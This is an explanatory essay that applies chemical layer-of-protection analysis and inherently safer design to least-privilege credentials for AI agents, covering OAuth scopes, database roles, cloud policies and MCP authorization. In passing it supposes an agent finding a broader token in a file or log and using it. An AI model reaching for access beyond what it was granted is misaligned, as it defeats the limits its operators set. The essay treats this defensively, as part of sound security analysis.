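# Least-privilege credentials for AI agents: inherently safer design or protection layer?

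## Agent credentials and the method for counting safeguards

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, with some freedom to choose its own steps. A coding agent, for example, can read and edit a program's files and run commands. Suppose a company has such an agent maintain its staging database, the copy on which engineers test changes before customers see them. The company also has a production database, which holds the real orders and accounts. The agent encounters an error in staging and issues a command to delete and rebuild the database. The engineers lose an hour if the command goes to staging, but the company loses its customers' records if the command goes to production and production accepts it.

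The agent's credential largely determines whether production accepts the command. A credential is the token, key, password or role that lets software act on a service under some identity. Many credentials carry a scope, a list of the operations or resources they permit. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator defines once and attaches to accounts. An account with only a read-only role can read data but cannot change or delete it. Users can also give an agent access through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act on an account at another service without learning the password.

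In the example, a narrow credential gives access only to the staging database, while a broad one, such as an administrator's key that somebody pasted in for convenience, gives access to both staging and production. With the broad credential, the agent's access to production is surplus privilege, meaning permission that an agent holds or can reach but does not need for its task. The definition includes permission the agent can reach because an agent with a narrow token may still find a broader one in a file.

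### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists it among eight design principles for protecting stored information. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper uses of privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects a misuse. Limiting damage and making misuse less likely are different benefits, and they enter a risk calculation in different places. Saltzer and Schroeder did not have such a calculation in mind. They offered their principles as warnings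 and advised designers who broke one to review the design carefully.

The rule of least privilege can be applied only if somebody can list what the job needs. That is tedious but possible for a payroll program with fixed steps. It is harder for an agent, which picks its steps as it goes. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raises the question of least privilege for agents whose "required actions might not be fully predictable". Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* quotes this question and calls it critical. Security agencies share the concern. When six agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, listed among the new risks privilege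 escalation, in which a program ends up with more permission than its owners meant it to have.

### Layer of protection analysis

None of this measures how much safer a narrow credential makes the company. Chemical engineers quantify safeguards with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often a given accident will happen, roughly to the nearest power of ten. Several companies developed it internally in the 1990s, and the first textbook appeared in 2001. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom originated the method, think analysts have probably since completed several million of these studies. Some of the originators wanted it as a defence against early standards that would have required automatic shutdown systems with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. LOPA gave credit for those existing safeguards,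 and there has been a temptation ever since to give them too much.

The analyst starts from a scenario, which pairs one cause with one consequence. AIChE's *LOPA*, a short definition from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, stresses that the analyst takes these pairs one at a time. The cause, called the initiating event, is the failure or error that starts the sequence, and its frequency is a number per year. Protection layers are safeguards between the cause and the consequence that can each stop the sequence. A demand is an occasion on which a layer has to act, and the layer's probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that it doesn't work when this happens. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, also expresses PFD as a risk reduction factor. A layer with a PFD of 0.01 works 99 times in 100 and makes the accident 100 times rarer, so its risk reduction factor is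 100.

The accident happens only if the initiating event occurs and every layer then fails, so the analyst multiplies:

**accident frequency = initiating event frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …**

The initiating event frequency is measured per year, while all the other terms are probabilities between zero and one. Bridges and Dowell still see analysts multiply two frequencies, which gives a result in "per year squared" that has no use here.

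The analyst then compares the calculated frequency with a target, which is the highest frequency that the company or its regulator will tolerate for a consequence of that severity. Primatech's example target for a single death is once in 100,000 years. If the calculated frequency is above the target, the plant needs to add a protection layer or improve an existing one.

### A tank that overflows

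Overfilling a petrol tank is a common worked example because of the December 2005 accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England. The University of Michigan's *Safety Module 2* (2021) describes how the gauge on Tank 912 stopped registering the level during filling, so the gauge's alarms did not sound. A separate high-level switch, which should have shut off the flow, also failed. Fuel overflowed, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded.

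Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analyses a fictitious depot of the same kind. Chambers, who works for Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), chose figures representative of the studies that companies submit to it, but does not endorse them for use elsewhere. The depot fills its tank from ships 50 times a year. About once in 200 fills, someone lines up the wrong tank, which may already be full. The initiating event frequency is therefore 0.005 × 50 = 0.25 a year, or once in four years. Three layers protect against an overflow: a high-level alarm to which the control-room operator responds, a level check by a second operator in the field, and an automatic trip with its own sensor. Each has a PFD of 0.1, so the tank overflows 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00025 times a year, or once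 in 4,000 years.

Some analyses also multiply by the probability of an enabling condition and by conditional modifiers. AIChE defines an enabling condition as a state that must hold for the initiating event to lead to harm, but that is neither a failure nor a protection layer. A conditional modifier is a probability that applies after the release, such as the chance that the vapour ignites or that someone is nearby.

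Chambers' depot has both, and the comparison between a human error and a broken gauge shows how the entries depend on the cause.

| Factor | Wrong tank lined up | Level gauge sticks or reads low |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event frequency | 0.25 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Enabling condition: a fill is under way | 1 (no credit) | 0.137 |
| Alarm and control-room operator | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Field operator's level check | 0.1 | 0.1 |
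| Independent automatic trip | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Conditional modifiers: ignition 0.8, people present 1, calm weather 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Explosion frequency | 0.000006 a year | 0.0000033 a year |

The alarm gets no credit in the right-hand column because it reads the same gauge that has just failed. The enabling condition reflects the fact that a gauge can break at any hour, but the tank can overflow only during the 1,200 hours a year when it is filling (1,200 / 8,760 = 0.137). It gets no credit in the wrong-tank column because the frequency of lining up the wrong tank is already based on the number of fills. Allowing for the filling hours as well would be double counting, which means taking credit for the same risk reduction twice.

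Both results miss the target, which Chambers sets at one explosion in ten million years. The depot also has three other causes to count. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the guidance that followed Buncefield, gives the general formula, which is to calculate the full product for each initiating event and add the products. For Chambers' five causes, the total is 0.0000219 explosions a year. To meet the target, the depot needs another safety system that fails no more than about once in 220 demands. An analyst who considered only the wrong-tank error would have accepted one failure in 60.

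### What counts as a layer

Not every precaution earns a place in the product. Under the HSE guidance, a protection layer has to be effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer can prevent the consequence without help from any other layer. It must be able to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm just detects the danger, so the analyst can count it only together with an operator who knows how to respond and a valve the operator can close.

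A layer is independent if it shares no component with the initiating event or with another layer. In the simplest form of the method, a shared sensor, valve or human operator disqualifies it, though more detailed studies sometimes accept "sufficient" independence after closely examining how each part can fail. In the database example, a confirmation prompt that the agent itself answers would fail this test, because whatever led the agent to issue the mistaken command is likely to lead it to approve the command too.

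A layer is auditable if people can keep checking its performance for as long as they claim credit for it. Bridges and colleagues give the example of relief valves, which open to let excess pressure out of a vessel. Several companies found that the valves failed on about 0.1% to 2% of demands. But plants often fit a manual shut-off valve beside the relief valve for maintenance, and workers had left the shut-off valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, even when a tag said it should be open. The committee drafting the industry's guidance decided that a relief valve with a shut-off valve beside it should be assigned a PFD of 0.1 until the site could prove a lower one. A safeguard's failure probability has to cover everything that can defeat it, including things around it that people don't think of as part of the device.

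Even a careful LOPA gives only a rough estimate. Bridges and colleagues say each factor could be off by about ten times in either direction. They don't expect the errors to cancel, because the same managers and maintenance crews affect all of the factors. As a warning, they cite nuclear power, where licensing studies estimated the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor per year, but the actual rate, by their count, is closer to one in a thousand. They would also drop enabling conditions and conditional modifiers from LOPA, because they have seen too many analysts use them to bring a bad result under the target.

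### Where a credential could go

All the safeguards at the depot are additions to a tank that can overflow. Inherently safer design means removing or shrinking a hazard, or making an accident less likely, through the design itself rather than through added safeguards. Writers on AI have begun to borrow the idea. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recommends designing systems without points of hazard, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reproduces an international standard's ranking, which places inherently safe design above guards and protective devices, and information for users last. Neither paper settles whether a narrow credential is inherently safer design or an added safeguard. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists least privilege with independent policy gates and kill switches as controls on agents, without sorting them by kind. Process-safety texts disagree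 about how a LOPA should account for inherently safer design.

Whether the credential counts as a protection layer depends largely on how the analyst words the initiating event. If the event is "the agent sends a delete command to production", the credential takes effect after it, when production receives the command, checks the credential's permissions and refuses. The credential then looks like a protection layer, and each such command is a demand on it.

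If the initiating event is instead defined as "the agent sends a delete command that production will obey", a staging-only credential makes that event rarer, because a second mistake has to come first, such as an engineer handing over the wrong key. The analyst then counts the credential's benefit as a lower initiating event frequency. An analyst could reach much the same result by treating surplus privilege as an enabling condition, a state that must hold before a stray command can do harm. The HSE guidance for fuel depots is a precedent for this ambiguity, since it lets an analyst enter an operator's cross-check either as an adjustment to the initiating event frequency or as part of a protection layer, depending on the circumstances.

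It may also be possible to remove the scenario from the analysis. The HSE guidance does this for a tank whose overflow arrangement makes a vapour cloud impossible, but notes that spilled fuel can still burn in a pool or leak into the ground. Similarly, the company might rule out deletion of its production database if no credential within the agent's reach could delete it, although the agent could still wreck the staging environment.

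A narrow credential could be counted as lowering the initiating event frequency, adding a protection layer, or removing the scenario, and each claim requires different evidence. To claim a lower initiating event frequency, the company must estimate how often an agent ends up with working authority over production. To claim a protection layer, it must estimate how often the access check would let a forbidden command through, and keep testing the check. To claim that the scenario is removed, it needs no failure rate but must prove that no other route exists, because one forgotten key in a configuration file would make the claim false.

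How often an agent acts can also change the calculation. Bridges and colleagues point out that multiplying demand frequency by PFD no longer works when demands reach a layer more than twice as often as anyone tests it. Their example is a layer with a PFD of 0.01, a yearly test and ten demands a year. Multiplying gives an accident every ten years, but the layer fails only about once in fifty years. Accidents cannot outnumber the layer's failures, so the analyst should use its failure rate as the initiating event frequency. The same would apply to a database's access check if an agent sent forbidden commands every day. The analyst would then use the rate at which somebody misconfigures the role, and would have to remove the credit for the role if it had already been counted as a layer.

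## What process-safety texts say about inherently safer design

Chemical engineers started to use the term inherently safer design in the late 1970s, well before companies developed LOPA in the 1990s. The idea therefore had no set place in the LOPA calculation, and later writers disagreed about where to put it. Calling a narrow credential inherently safer design thus doesn't settle where the credential belongs in the calculation.

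### Kletz and the four strategies

The idea of inherently safer design followed a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England. *How to Make Process Plants Inherently Safer*, from the US National Society of Professional Engineers, describes how temporary piping between two reactors failed and released 40 tons of hot cyclohexane vapour. The vapour exploded and killed 28 people. Until then, companies had mostly tried to control such hazards with better procedures, extra interlocks and emergency plans. Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, proposed changing the process to eliminate the hazard or greatly reduce it.

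Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety engineer writing in the magazine CEP (2012), traces inherently safer design to Kletz's 1977 lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", published in 1978. Kletz complained that designers of plants with large stocks of dangerous material had given no thought to the size of the stock. Kletz did not want to ban such plants, but expected many designers to find that they could reduce the stock. *Inherently Safer Plants*, a later review by Kletz, explains that plants like Flixborough held so much because only a little of the raw material reacted on each pass, so they had to keep heating and recycling the rest.

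In this literature, a hazard is a physical or chemical characteristic that could cause harm, such as the toxicity of chlorine. A full petrol tank is a hazard even if it never overflows. AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) groups the ways of reducing hazards into four strategies: minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

The standard example of why to minimise is the 1984 leak of methyl isocyanate from a plant at Bhopal, India, the deadliest accident in the industry's history. The plant stored this toxic chemical for convenience, although it could have fed it straight into the next step of the process. The worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of a hundred tons from a tank, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. Within a year of the accident, many companies had reduced or eliminated similar stocks.

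Kletz illustrates substitution with a unit that purifies helium by passing it over very cold carbon. If the helium contains too much oxygen, the carbon absorbs the oxygen and the mixture can explode. Silica gel purifies the helium less efficiently, but it doesn't burn, so the explosion cannot occur.

Moderating means using a material in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, gives the example of a plant that replaced pure ammonia with a 28% solution in water. The dangerous cloud from a leak would then travel as little as one-tenth the distance.

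Simplifying removes opportunities for mistakes. In one of Kletz's cases, two valves stood on different floors, so two people had to coordinate to operate them. Moving one valve next to the other removed the chance of a misunderstanding.

These strategies affect different parts of a risk estimate. *Making Facilities Safer by Design* (Ellis, 2014), which is based partly on HSE guidance, lists substitution, minimisation and moderation as ways to make an accident less severe, and simplification as a way to make it less likely. In LOPA, reducing an accident's severity loosens the target, while reducing its likelihood lowers the calculated frequency.

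### How engineers rank safety measures

Engineers usually rank inherently safer design first, followed by passive, active and procedural measures. Hendershot illustrates the ranking with a lawn mower. A string trimmer is inherently safer because it has no sharp blade. The metal deck of an ordinary mower is a passive measure because it keeps feet away from the blade just by being there. A switch that disengages the blade when the user lets go of the handle is active, and a rule about wearing steel-toed shoes is procedural. Hendershot says this order of reliability holds "usually (but not always)", and warns that removing one hazard can introduce another. For example, carbon dioxide can replace a flammable solvent, but only at high temperature and pressure.

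Writers disagree about how much counts as inherently safer design. HSE's broad definition, which Ellis quotes, covers any attempt to avoid hazards, or to reduce their size, severity or likelihood, through careful attention to the fundamental design and layout. Hendershot gives a stricter test in Chemical Processing's *Rethink your approach to process safety* (2007). The design must remove the hazard in a way so fundamental that nobody can change or defeat it without altering the process. Replacing a flammable solvent with water passes this test, because the water won't burn even if someone misses an inspection or closes a valve.

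Kletz draws a similar line between inherent and passive safety. Fire insulation is passive because nobody has to switch it on, but it can fall off, or workers can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. The inherently safer solution is to use a material that doesn't burn, so there is no fire to insulate against.

A strong pressure vessel is harder to classify. In 2004 Hendershot gave the example of a runaway reaction that could reach 120 pounds per square inch in a vessel built for 200. Hendershot calls this passive, because the pressure can still build up and the vessel only contains it. But Ellis puts a vessel that can withstand the highest credible pressure under "elimination", the best kind of inherent safety. In 2012 Hendershot wrote in CEP that the label doesn't matter if the design is appropriate.

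That advice is sensible for a designer, who only has to decide whether to build the vessel. But an analyst has to include the vessel somewhere in a calculation, and the label can affect where. The strict test counts against calling the vessel inherently safe, because corrosion can thin its walls even if nobody changes the process.

Some writers have tried to deal with such cases by dividing inherently safer design into two grades, but they disagree about whether the second grade is separate from layers of protection. The conference paper *A Conceptual Approach to the Evaluation of Layers of Protection* (2011) describes first-order design as eliminating the hazard and second-order solutions as layers of protection, some better than others. New Jersey's *IST workshop sample worksheets*, which guide companies through a safety review, have teams consider first-order design, then second-order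 design, and only then layers of protection. The same safeguard could therefore count as second-order inherently safer design in the conference paper but as an ordinary layer of protection in the worksheets.

### Removing the scenario

An analyst gives a design feature the most credit by leaving the scenario it prevents out of the LOPA. HSE's guidance for fuel depots permits this for a tank whose overflow arrangement makes a vapour cloud impossible. Kletz's silica gel would justify leaving out an explosion in the helium purifier. The analyst doesn't need a failure rate for the silica gel because it can't burn.

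People can be wrong about what is impossible. Bridges and colleagues consider how analysts would have done a LOPA of an overfilled petrol tank before the Buncefield explosion. They think most would have expected the fuel to collect inside the wall around the tank and burn as a pool, because engineers believed that petrol did not easily explode. The analysis would have underestimated the consequence, and the safeguards that engineers now consider necessary would have seemed excessive. An analyst who relies on a protection layer must at least assign it some chance of failure, but once a scenario has been struck out as impossible, there is no number left for later evidence to correct.

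### Making the initiating event rarer

Hendershot's conference paper *Inherently Safer Design* (2011) says that such design can make an accident less likely without changing its consequences, contrary to a common belief that it works only by reducing them. Hendershot suggests that a LOPA analyst can treat this as a lower initiating event frequency rather than as an extra or more reliable protection layer. The Chemical Engineer's *Words from the Wise* (2022) reads Kletz similarly and includes reducing the chance that a hazard occurs among the aims of the approach.

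The 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, shows what such a design might look like. Ellis describes how a corroded carbon steel pipe ruptured and 19 people narrowly escaped the vapour cloud before it ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the fire, said that a more corrosion-resistant metal may be an inherently safer choice for this kind of corrosion. A pipe made of better steel would carry the same hot hydrocarbons, and a rupture would be just as dangerous. But corrosion would cause ruptures less often, so the analyst would reduce the frequency of the initiating event.

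Published frequency tables give lower values for some simplifications in the same way. *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* (Kazarians and Busby, 2018) lists a typical human error frequency of 0.1 a year for a task that workers perform more than once a month, and 0.01 a year for a rarer task. A plant that redesigned a weekly manual operation to occur only twice a year could therefore claim a tenfold reduction in error frequency.

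The same list gives a frequency of 0.1 a year for the failure of one check valve, which stops fluid from flowing backwards, and 0.01 for two in series. The second valve is an added device of the kind Kletz hoped to avoid, but it lowers the initiating event frequency. A lower frequency therefore doesn't prove that a feature is inherently safer.

The claim in Hendershot's paper is about designs that reduce likelihood, so it does not support a rule that all inherently safer design belongs in the initiating event. For example, if a plant stores one ton of a toxic chemical instead of a hundred, its pipes may leak just as often as before.

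### Counting the design as a layer

CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the first textbook on the method, can be read as treating inherently safer design either as separate from protection layers or as one of them. It says the method can help designers choose a process with lower initiating event frequencies, smaller consequences or better protection layers. But its list of the protection layers in a typical plant starts with the process design, "including inherently safer concepts", and its index files process design under independent protection layers. Hendershot reviewed the book and worked for the same company as Arthur Dowell, who chaired the committee that wrote it, so the different treatments don't come from rival schools.

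Treating an inherently safer design as a protection layer means giving it a probability of failure on demand. GE Vernova's *Passive IPLs*, a manual page for its LOPA software, includes "Inherently Safe design" in its default list of passive layers, which reduce risk without taking action or changing the state of the system.

| Passive layer in GE Vernova's software | Lowest PFD | Highest PFD | Default PFD |
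|---|---|---|---|
| Dike | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Blast wall or bunker | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Flame or detonation arrestor | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Inherently safe design | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The list probably derives from the CCPS book. A page of the book that AIChE has posted contains the corresponding table for active layers, which also gives a range from the literature beside a single screening value. For a relief valve, the range is 0.00001 to 0.1 and the screening value is 0.01.

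GE Vernova's range for inherently safe design covers a factor of 100,000, which suggests that the entry combines features with little in common. The default also gives inherently safe design the same credit as a dike and a tenth of the credit of a blast wall, which is odd because engineers normally rank inherent measures above passive ones. Users can change the values, but Bridges and colleagues report that analysts often pick numbers from lists without checking that they apply to the plant. They consider this a major problem with how companies use LOPA.

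A design that counts as a protection layer also has to pass the tests for one. Dowell, in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, exempts dikes and other passive layers from having to detect the danger and decide what to do, but a dike still has to hold the spill.

According to *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an undated post on an automation forum, some companies assume that an inherently safer design makes certain scenarios impossible, while others give the design a nonzero probability of failure. A forum post is weak evidence of industry practice, but the claim is at least plausible, since Kazarians and Busby say that many large corporations have written their own internal rules for LOPA.

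### The design column in the IEC draft

IEC 61511 is the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a November 2000 draft of the standard's guidance on LOPA. The draft includes a worksheet in which the first protection-layer column is "general process design". This column is for design features that make the harmful event less likely once the initiating cause has occurred.

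The draft's example is a pipe with an outer jacket, which contains the material if the inner pipe leaks. Better steel, as at Richmond, would prevent some leaks from starting. If the initiating event is a leak from the inner pipe, the steel lowers that event's frequency and the jacket gets a separate factor.

The draft then works through an example in which a reactor could overheat and rupture a plastic column, releasing flammable vapour. The reactor loses its cooling water once in ten years. The team enters 0.1 in the design column, then 0.1 each for the control system, an operator's response to an alarm and restricted access to the area, and 0.01 for a relief valve. The result is 0.0000001 a year, or once in ten million years.

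The 0.1 in the design column has little to do with Kletz's idea. The team assigns it because the area has explosion-proof electrical equipment and a procedure for controlling replacements, which make a source of ignition less likely but leave the vapour as flammable as before. In effect the figure is a probability of ignition, which other analysts would enter as a conditional modifier. When the draft later calculates the risk of a death from fire, it leaves out the usual ignition factor because the design column already includes it.

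Inherently safer design appears again at the end of the procedure. If the estimated frequency is still above the company's limit, the team should look for inherently safer changes before adding an automatic safety system, then update the worksheet and recalculate. The draft doesn't specify which column to update, so the team has to decide whether a change belongs under cause, design or outcome severity.

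The instruction to consider design first addresses a problem noted in a 2016 AIChE conference abstract, which says that applying LOPA too rigidly can lead engineers to bypass inherently safe designs in favour of instrumented solutions. A worksheet makes it easy to see what another shutdown system would contribute, since the system has its own column and a standard failure probability, but the benefit of a smaller tank is harder to see if the form has no obvious place for it.

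### Shrinking the consequence

A smaller tank can help a plant meet its risk target even if it changes none of the frequencies in the calculation. Kazarians and Busby give example targets of one accident in 10,000 years for a single death and one in 1,000 years for a permanent partial disability. Suppose a plant reduces its stock of a toxic chemical until the worst leak could disable someone but not kill them. That leak is as frequent as before, but under these targets the plant can now tolerate it ten times as often. The analyst accounts for this by choosing a lower severity category, and should not multiply by another factor for the same improvement.

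Reducing the consequences of an accident can increase its frequency. In Chemical Processing, Hendershot gives the example of a plant that can receive chlorine in either one-ton cylinders or a 90-ton railway tank car. People who live several miles away would prefer the cylinders, because a leak from one probably wouldn't reach them. The plant's operators would prefer the tank car, because they would connect and disconnect it once instead of 90 times, with a risk of exposure each time. In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the cylinders would lower the severity for the neighbours but raise the initiating event frequency for the operators, so an analysis that covered only one group would miss the trade-off.

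### When the texts conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once the analyst specifies the feature and the initiating event. Hendershot's 2011 account fits the example of the better steel, and the IEC draft's column fits the example of the jacket. Neither justifies counting a smaller chemical stock anywhere except in the consequence.

Texts disagree about how to treat a strong pressure vessel. Take a reactor that loses its cooling once in ten years and has no protection except a vessel that can withstand the resulting pressure. An analyst following Ellis could treat the hazard as eliminated and drop the scenario. The IEC draft lists such a vessel as a protection layer with a PFD of 0.0001 or better, which gives a rupture at most once in 100,000 years. GE Vernova's software default of 0.01 for inherently safe design gives a rupture once in 1,000 years. If a rupture would kill one person,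 the vessel comfortably meets Kazarians and Busby's example target with the draft's figure but misses it by a factor of ten with the software's default.

Hendershot's approach of lowering the initiating event frequency doesn't settle the question, because a thicker vessel doesn't make a loss of cooling water less likely. The analyst could instead define the initiating event as pressure above the vessel's rating, and a thicker wall would make that event rarer. But the analyst could not then also claim the vessel as a layer, because the frequency would already include its benefit.

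The draft's figure for the vessel applies only if the plant understands how the vessel corrodes, and inspects and repairs it. Dowell (1999), in *Layer of protection analysis and inherently safer processes*, discussed this kind of condition two years before the CCPS book appeared. Dowell showed how to estimate the risk reduction from some inherently safer features, which can lower the reliability a plant needs from its automatic safety system or make the system unnecessary. The paper also covered the maintenance that some of these features need, and management of change, the formal review a plant carries out before modifying equipment or procedures.

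Maintenance and management of change guard against different failures. A feature that needs maintenance fails the strict test of inherent safety because it can deteriorate even when everyone runs the process as designed. A feature that passes the test can still need management of change. For example, a plant that replaces a flammable solvent with water needs no maintenance to keep the water nonflammable, but an engineer who wants a faster process might bring the solvent back years later without knowing why the plant gave it up.

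A plant therefore still has to look after a feature that is called inherent. Bridges and colleagues allow no credit for a protection layer that a plant doesn't maintain well enough to achieve its stated failure probability, and they apply a similar rule to the causes behind initiating events. The plant would have to inspect the strong vessel whichever side of the calculation it appeared on. It would also have to review any new recipe before using it, because a reaction that generates more pressure could exceed the vessel's rating even if the steel were in perfect condition.

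## How scopes, roles and grants stop an action

A token or password is only a string of characters and can't block anything. The service that receives the command, or another program on the way there, does the blocking. A company that wants credit for a narrow credential therefore has to know which program compares the agent's command with its permissions, and what could make that program give the wrong answer, just as an engineer who wants credit for a strong vessel has to know what pressure its walls can take.

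### One request through OAuth

Before OAuth, users gave applications their passwords. According to *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), this gave each application far more access than it needed, and a user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which locked out all the others too. OAuth instead gives each application its own access token, with a scope and usually an expiry time.

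Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the reports in an online file store. The application that runs the agent sends the user's browser to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens for the file store, with a request for a scope such as `files:read`. The server checks who the user is and prompts them to allow or refuse the access. If the user consents, the server returns a single-use code, which should expire within ten minutes, and the application exchanges the code for an access token. The server can grant a narrower scope than the application requested, but must then report the granted scope to the application.

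The application attaches the token to each request it makes for the agent. The file store must check that the token hasn't expired and that its scope covers the request. The scope `files:read` lets the agent read a report, but if the agent tries to overwrite it, the store refuses the request, typically with the error `insufficient_scope`.

The limit therefore depends on the file store's check. Hardt requires the check but leaves each service to decide how to do it. Some tokens contain signed permissions, while others are references that the service uses to look the permissions up. In both cases, a developer who forgets to check the scope for one operation leaves that operation open to every valid token. The store also has to check the user's own rights, since `files:read` shouldn't give access to a colleague's private files. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting agents to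 tools, and its *Security Best Practices* lists relying on a token's scopes without further checks at the server as a common mistake.

Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use (Jones and Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*). An agent that finds one in a log file can therefore use it. Some newer tokens also require proof that the caller holds a secret key, so a leaked token is useless without the key.

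### A database role that can only read

A database keeps its own list of who may do what. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, an administrator can create a role for the agent and grant it SELECT, the privilege to read rows, on the `orders` table. The agent logs in under that role. When it sends a command to delete orders, PostgreSQL checks the access list of each table the command touches for the privileges the command needs. The role has no DELETE privilege on `orders`, so PostgreSQL returns a "permission denied" error and removes nothing.

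Only a database's owner or a superuser can delete it, and ownership is separate from the privileges in those lists. PostgreSQL skips almost all permission checks for a superuser, so a read-only role gives no protection if the agent also has the superuser's password.

If the staging and production databases run on separate servers, the production server has no record of the agent's staging role and rejects its login. If both databases are on one PostgreSQL server, they share one list of roles, and by default every role has permission to connect to both. The agent could then log in to production, and only its lack of privileges there would protect the data.

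### A cloud access policy

Many companies rent their database servers from a cloud provider, which has a separate set of permissions for the servers. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), an administrator attaches a policy to the agent's identity. The policy lists actions, the resources they apply to and any conditions, such as the network address a request must come from. AWS refuses every request that no policy allows. It also refuses any request that an applicable policy explicitly denies, even if another policy allows it. A rule that denies deletion of the production server will therefore still work if somebody later gives the agent full access by mistake, provided the agent can't use that access to remove the rule.

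The cloud policy and the database role protect the same data against different commands. An agent whose database role allows only SELECT can still destroy the orders if it holds a cloud key that can delete the server, a risk that an analyst who checked only the role would miss.

Cloud providers have adapted these controls for agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how AWS can restrict which groups of tools an agent may call, Google can attach a separate credential to each tool, and Microsoft can give the agent's program its own role. None of these controls can detect whether a permitted call serves the user's task. A policy that lets the agent delete the staging database allows the deletion whether the agent is doing a routine rebuild or has misread an error message.

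### Ways to narrow a token

Staging and production may both recognize a scope such as `db:write`, so a token can also carry an audience, which names the service the token is for. Production should reject a token whose audience is staging, even if its scope covers the command. Like the scope, the audience works only if the service checks it.

Scopes are also too coarse for many tasks. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell's *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* gives the example of a request to transfer 45 euros to one merchant, which an ordinary scope cannot express. Their extension lets an application send a structured request with fields for the amount, the recipient and the account. An application can also request permission to read one directory and write to a single file within it.

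These detailed requests can grant more than their author intended. A request that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" covers all four combinations, so an application that needs only to read contacts and write photos has to send two separate objects. There is also no standard way to tell whether one request covers more than another, because each service defines its own fields. A value such as "admin" may or may not include everything else.

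Services also lack a common way to tell an application which details are missing from its token. In the mailing-list exchange *RAR's equivalent of insufficient_scope* (2025), Dmitry Telegin pointed out that the RAR extension defines no error for this, and Vladimir Dzhuvinov replied that the existing `insufficient_scope` error would work. The IETF draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (June 2026) proposes a dedicated error message that would also include instructions for fixing the request.

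Another extension lets a program trade one token for another. In an example from *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a service receives a user's token and needs to call a backend service. It sends the token to the authorization server and gets back a new one for the backend service, valid for one minute. The new token can have a narrower scope, but the exchange normally leaves the original valid, so an agent that holds both is no more limited than before. The exchange restricts the agent only if another program keeps the broad token and gives the agent just the narrow one.

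Token exchange can also record who is acting for whom. A token may name both the user and the agent, so that the service can apply different rules to each. If the agent hands the work to a second agent, the new token can list both agents, but Jones and colleagues forbid services from using the earlier agent's identity, which is included only as history, to decide on access. McGuinness (2026) notes in the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards still have no consistent way to represent these relationships across token types.

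Short lifetimes limit how long a lost or stolen token is useful. They do little to prevent an agent's own mistakes, because even a one-minute token lasts long enough to run a delete command. Many applications also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again, so an application with a one-hour access token may keep its access for weeks.

A company can go further and give the agent no standing access. Surapani and colleagues call this just-in-time provisioning. The agent has a basic identity that proves which program it is, and receives permission to act only after a separate system evaluates the user, the policy and the specific request. For example, the staging agent might receive a production role for ten minutes after an engineer approves a planned change. If the system approved every request automatically, the agent would have production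 access whenever it requested it.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which programs called MCP servers offer tools to an agent's application. Developers created 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, according to a study cited by Surapani and colleagues.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026), which sets out the current rules, makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow a version of OAuth. Servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the application should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that programs inherit. A local tool may therefore run with whatever keys a developer has left there.

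The Model Context Protocol (2026) requires an application to name the web server for which it wants a token. The server must reject tokens issued for any other audience and must not pass the application's token on to another service. The protocol now also forbids an application from using credentials issued by one authorization server with another. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, the July revision refines established OAuth practice and adds no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

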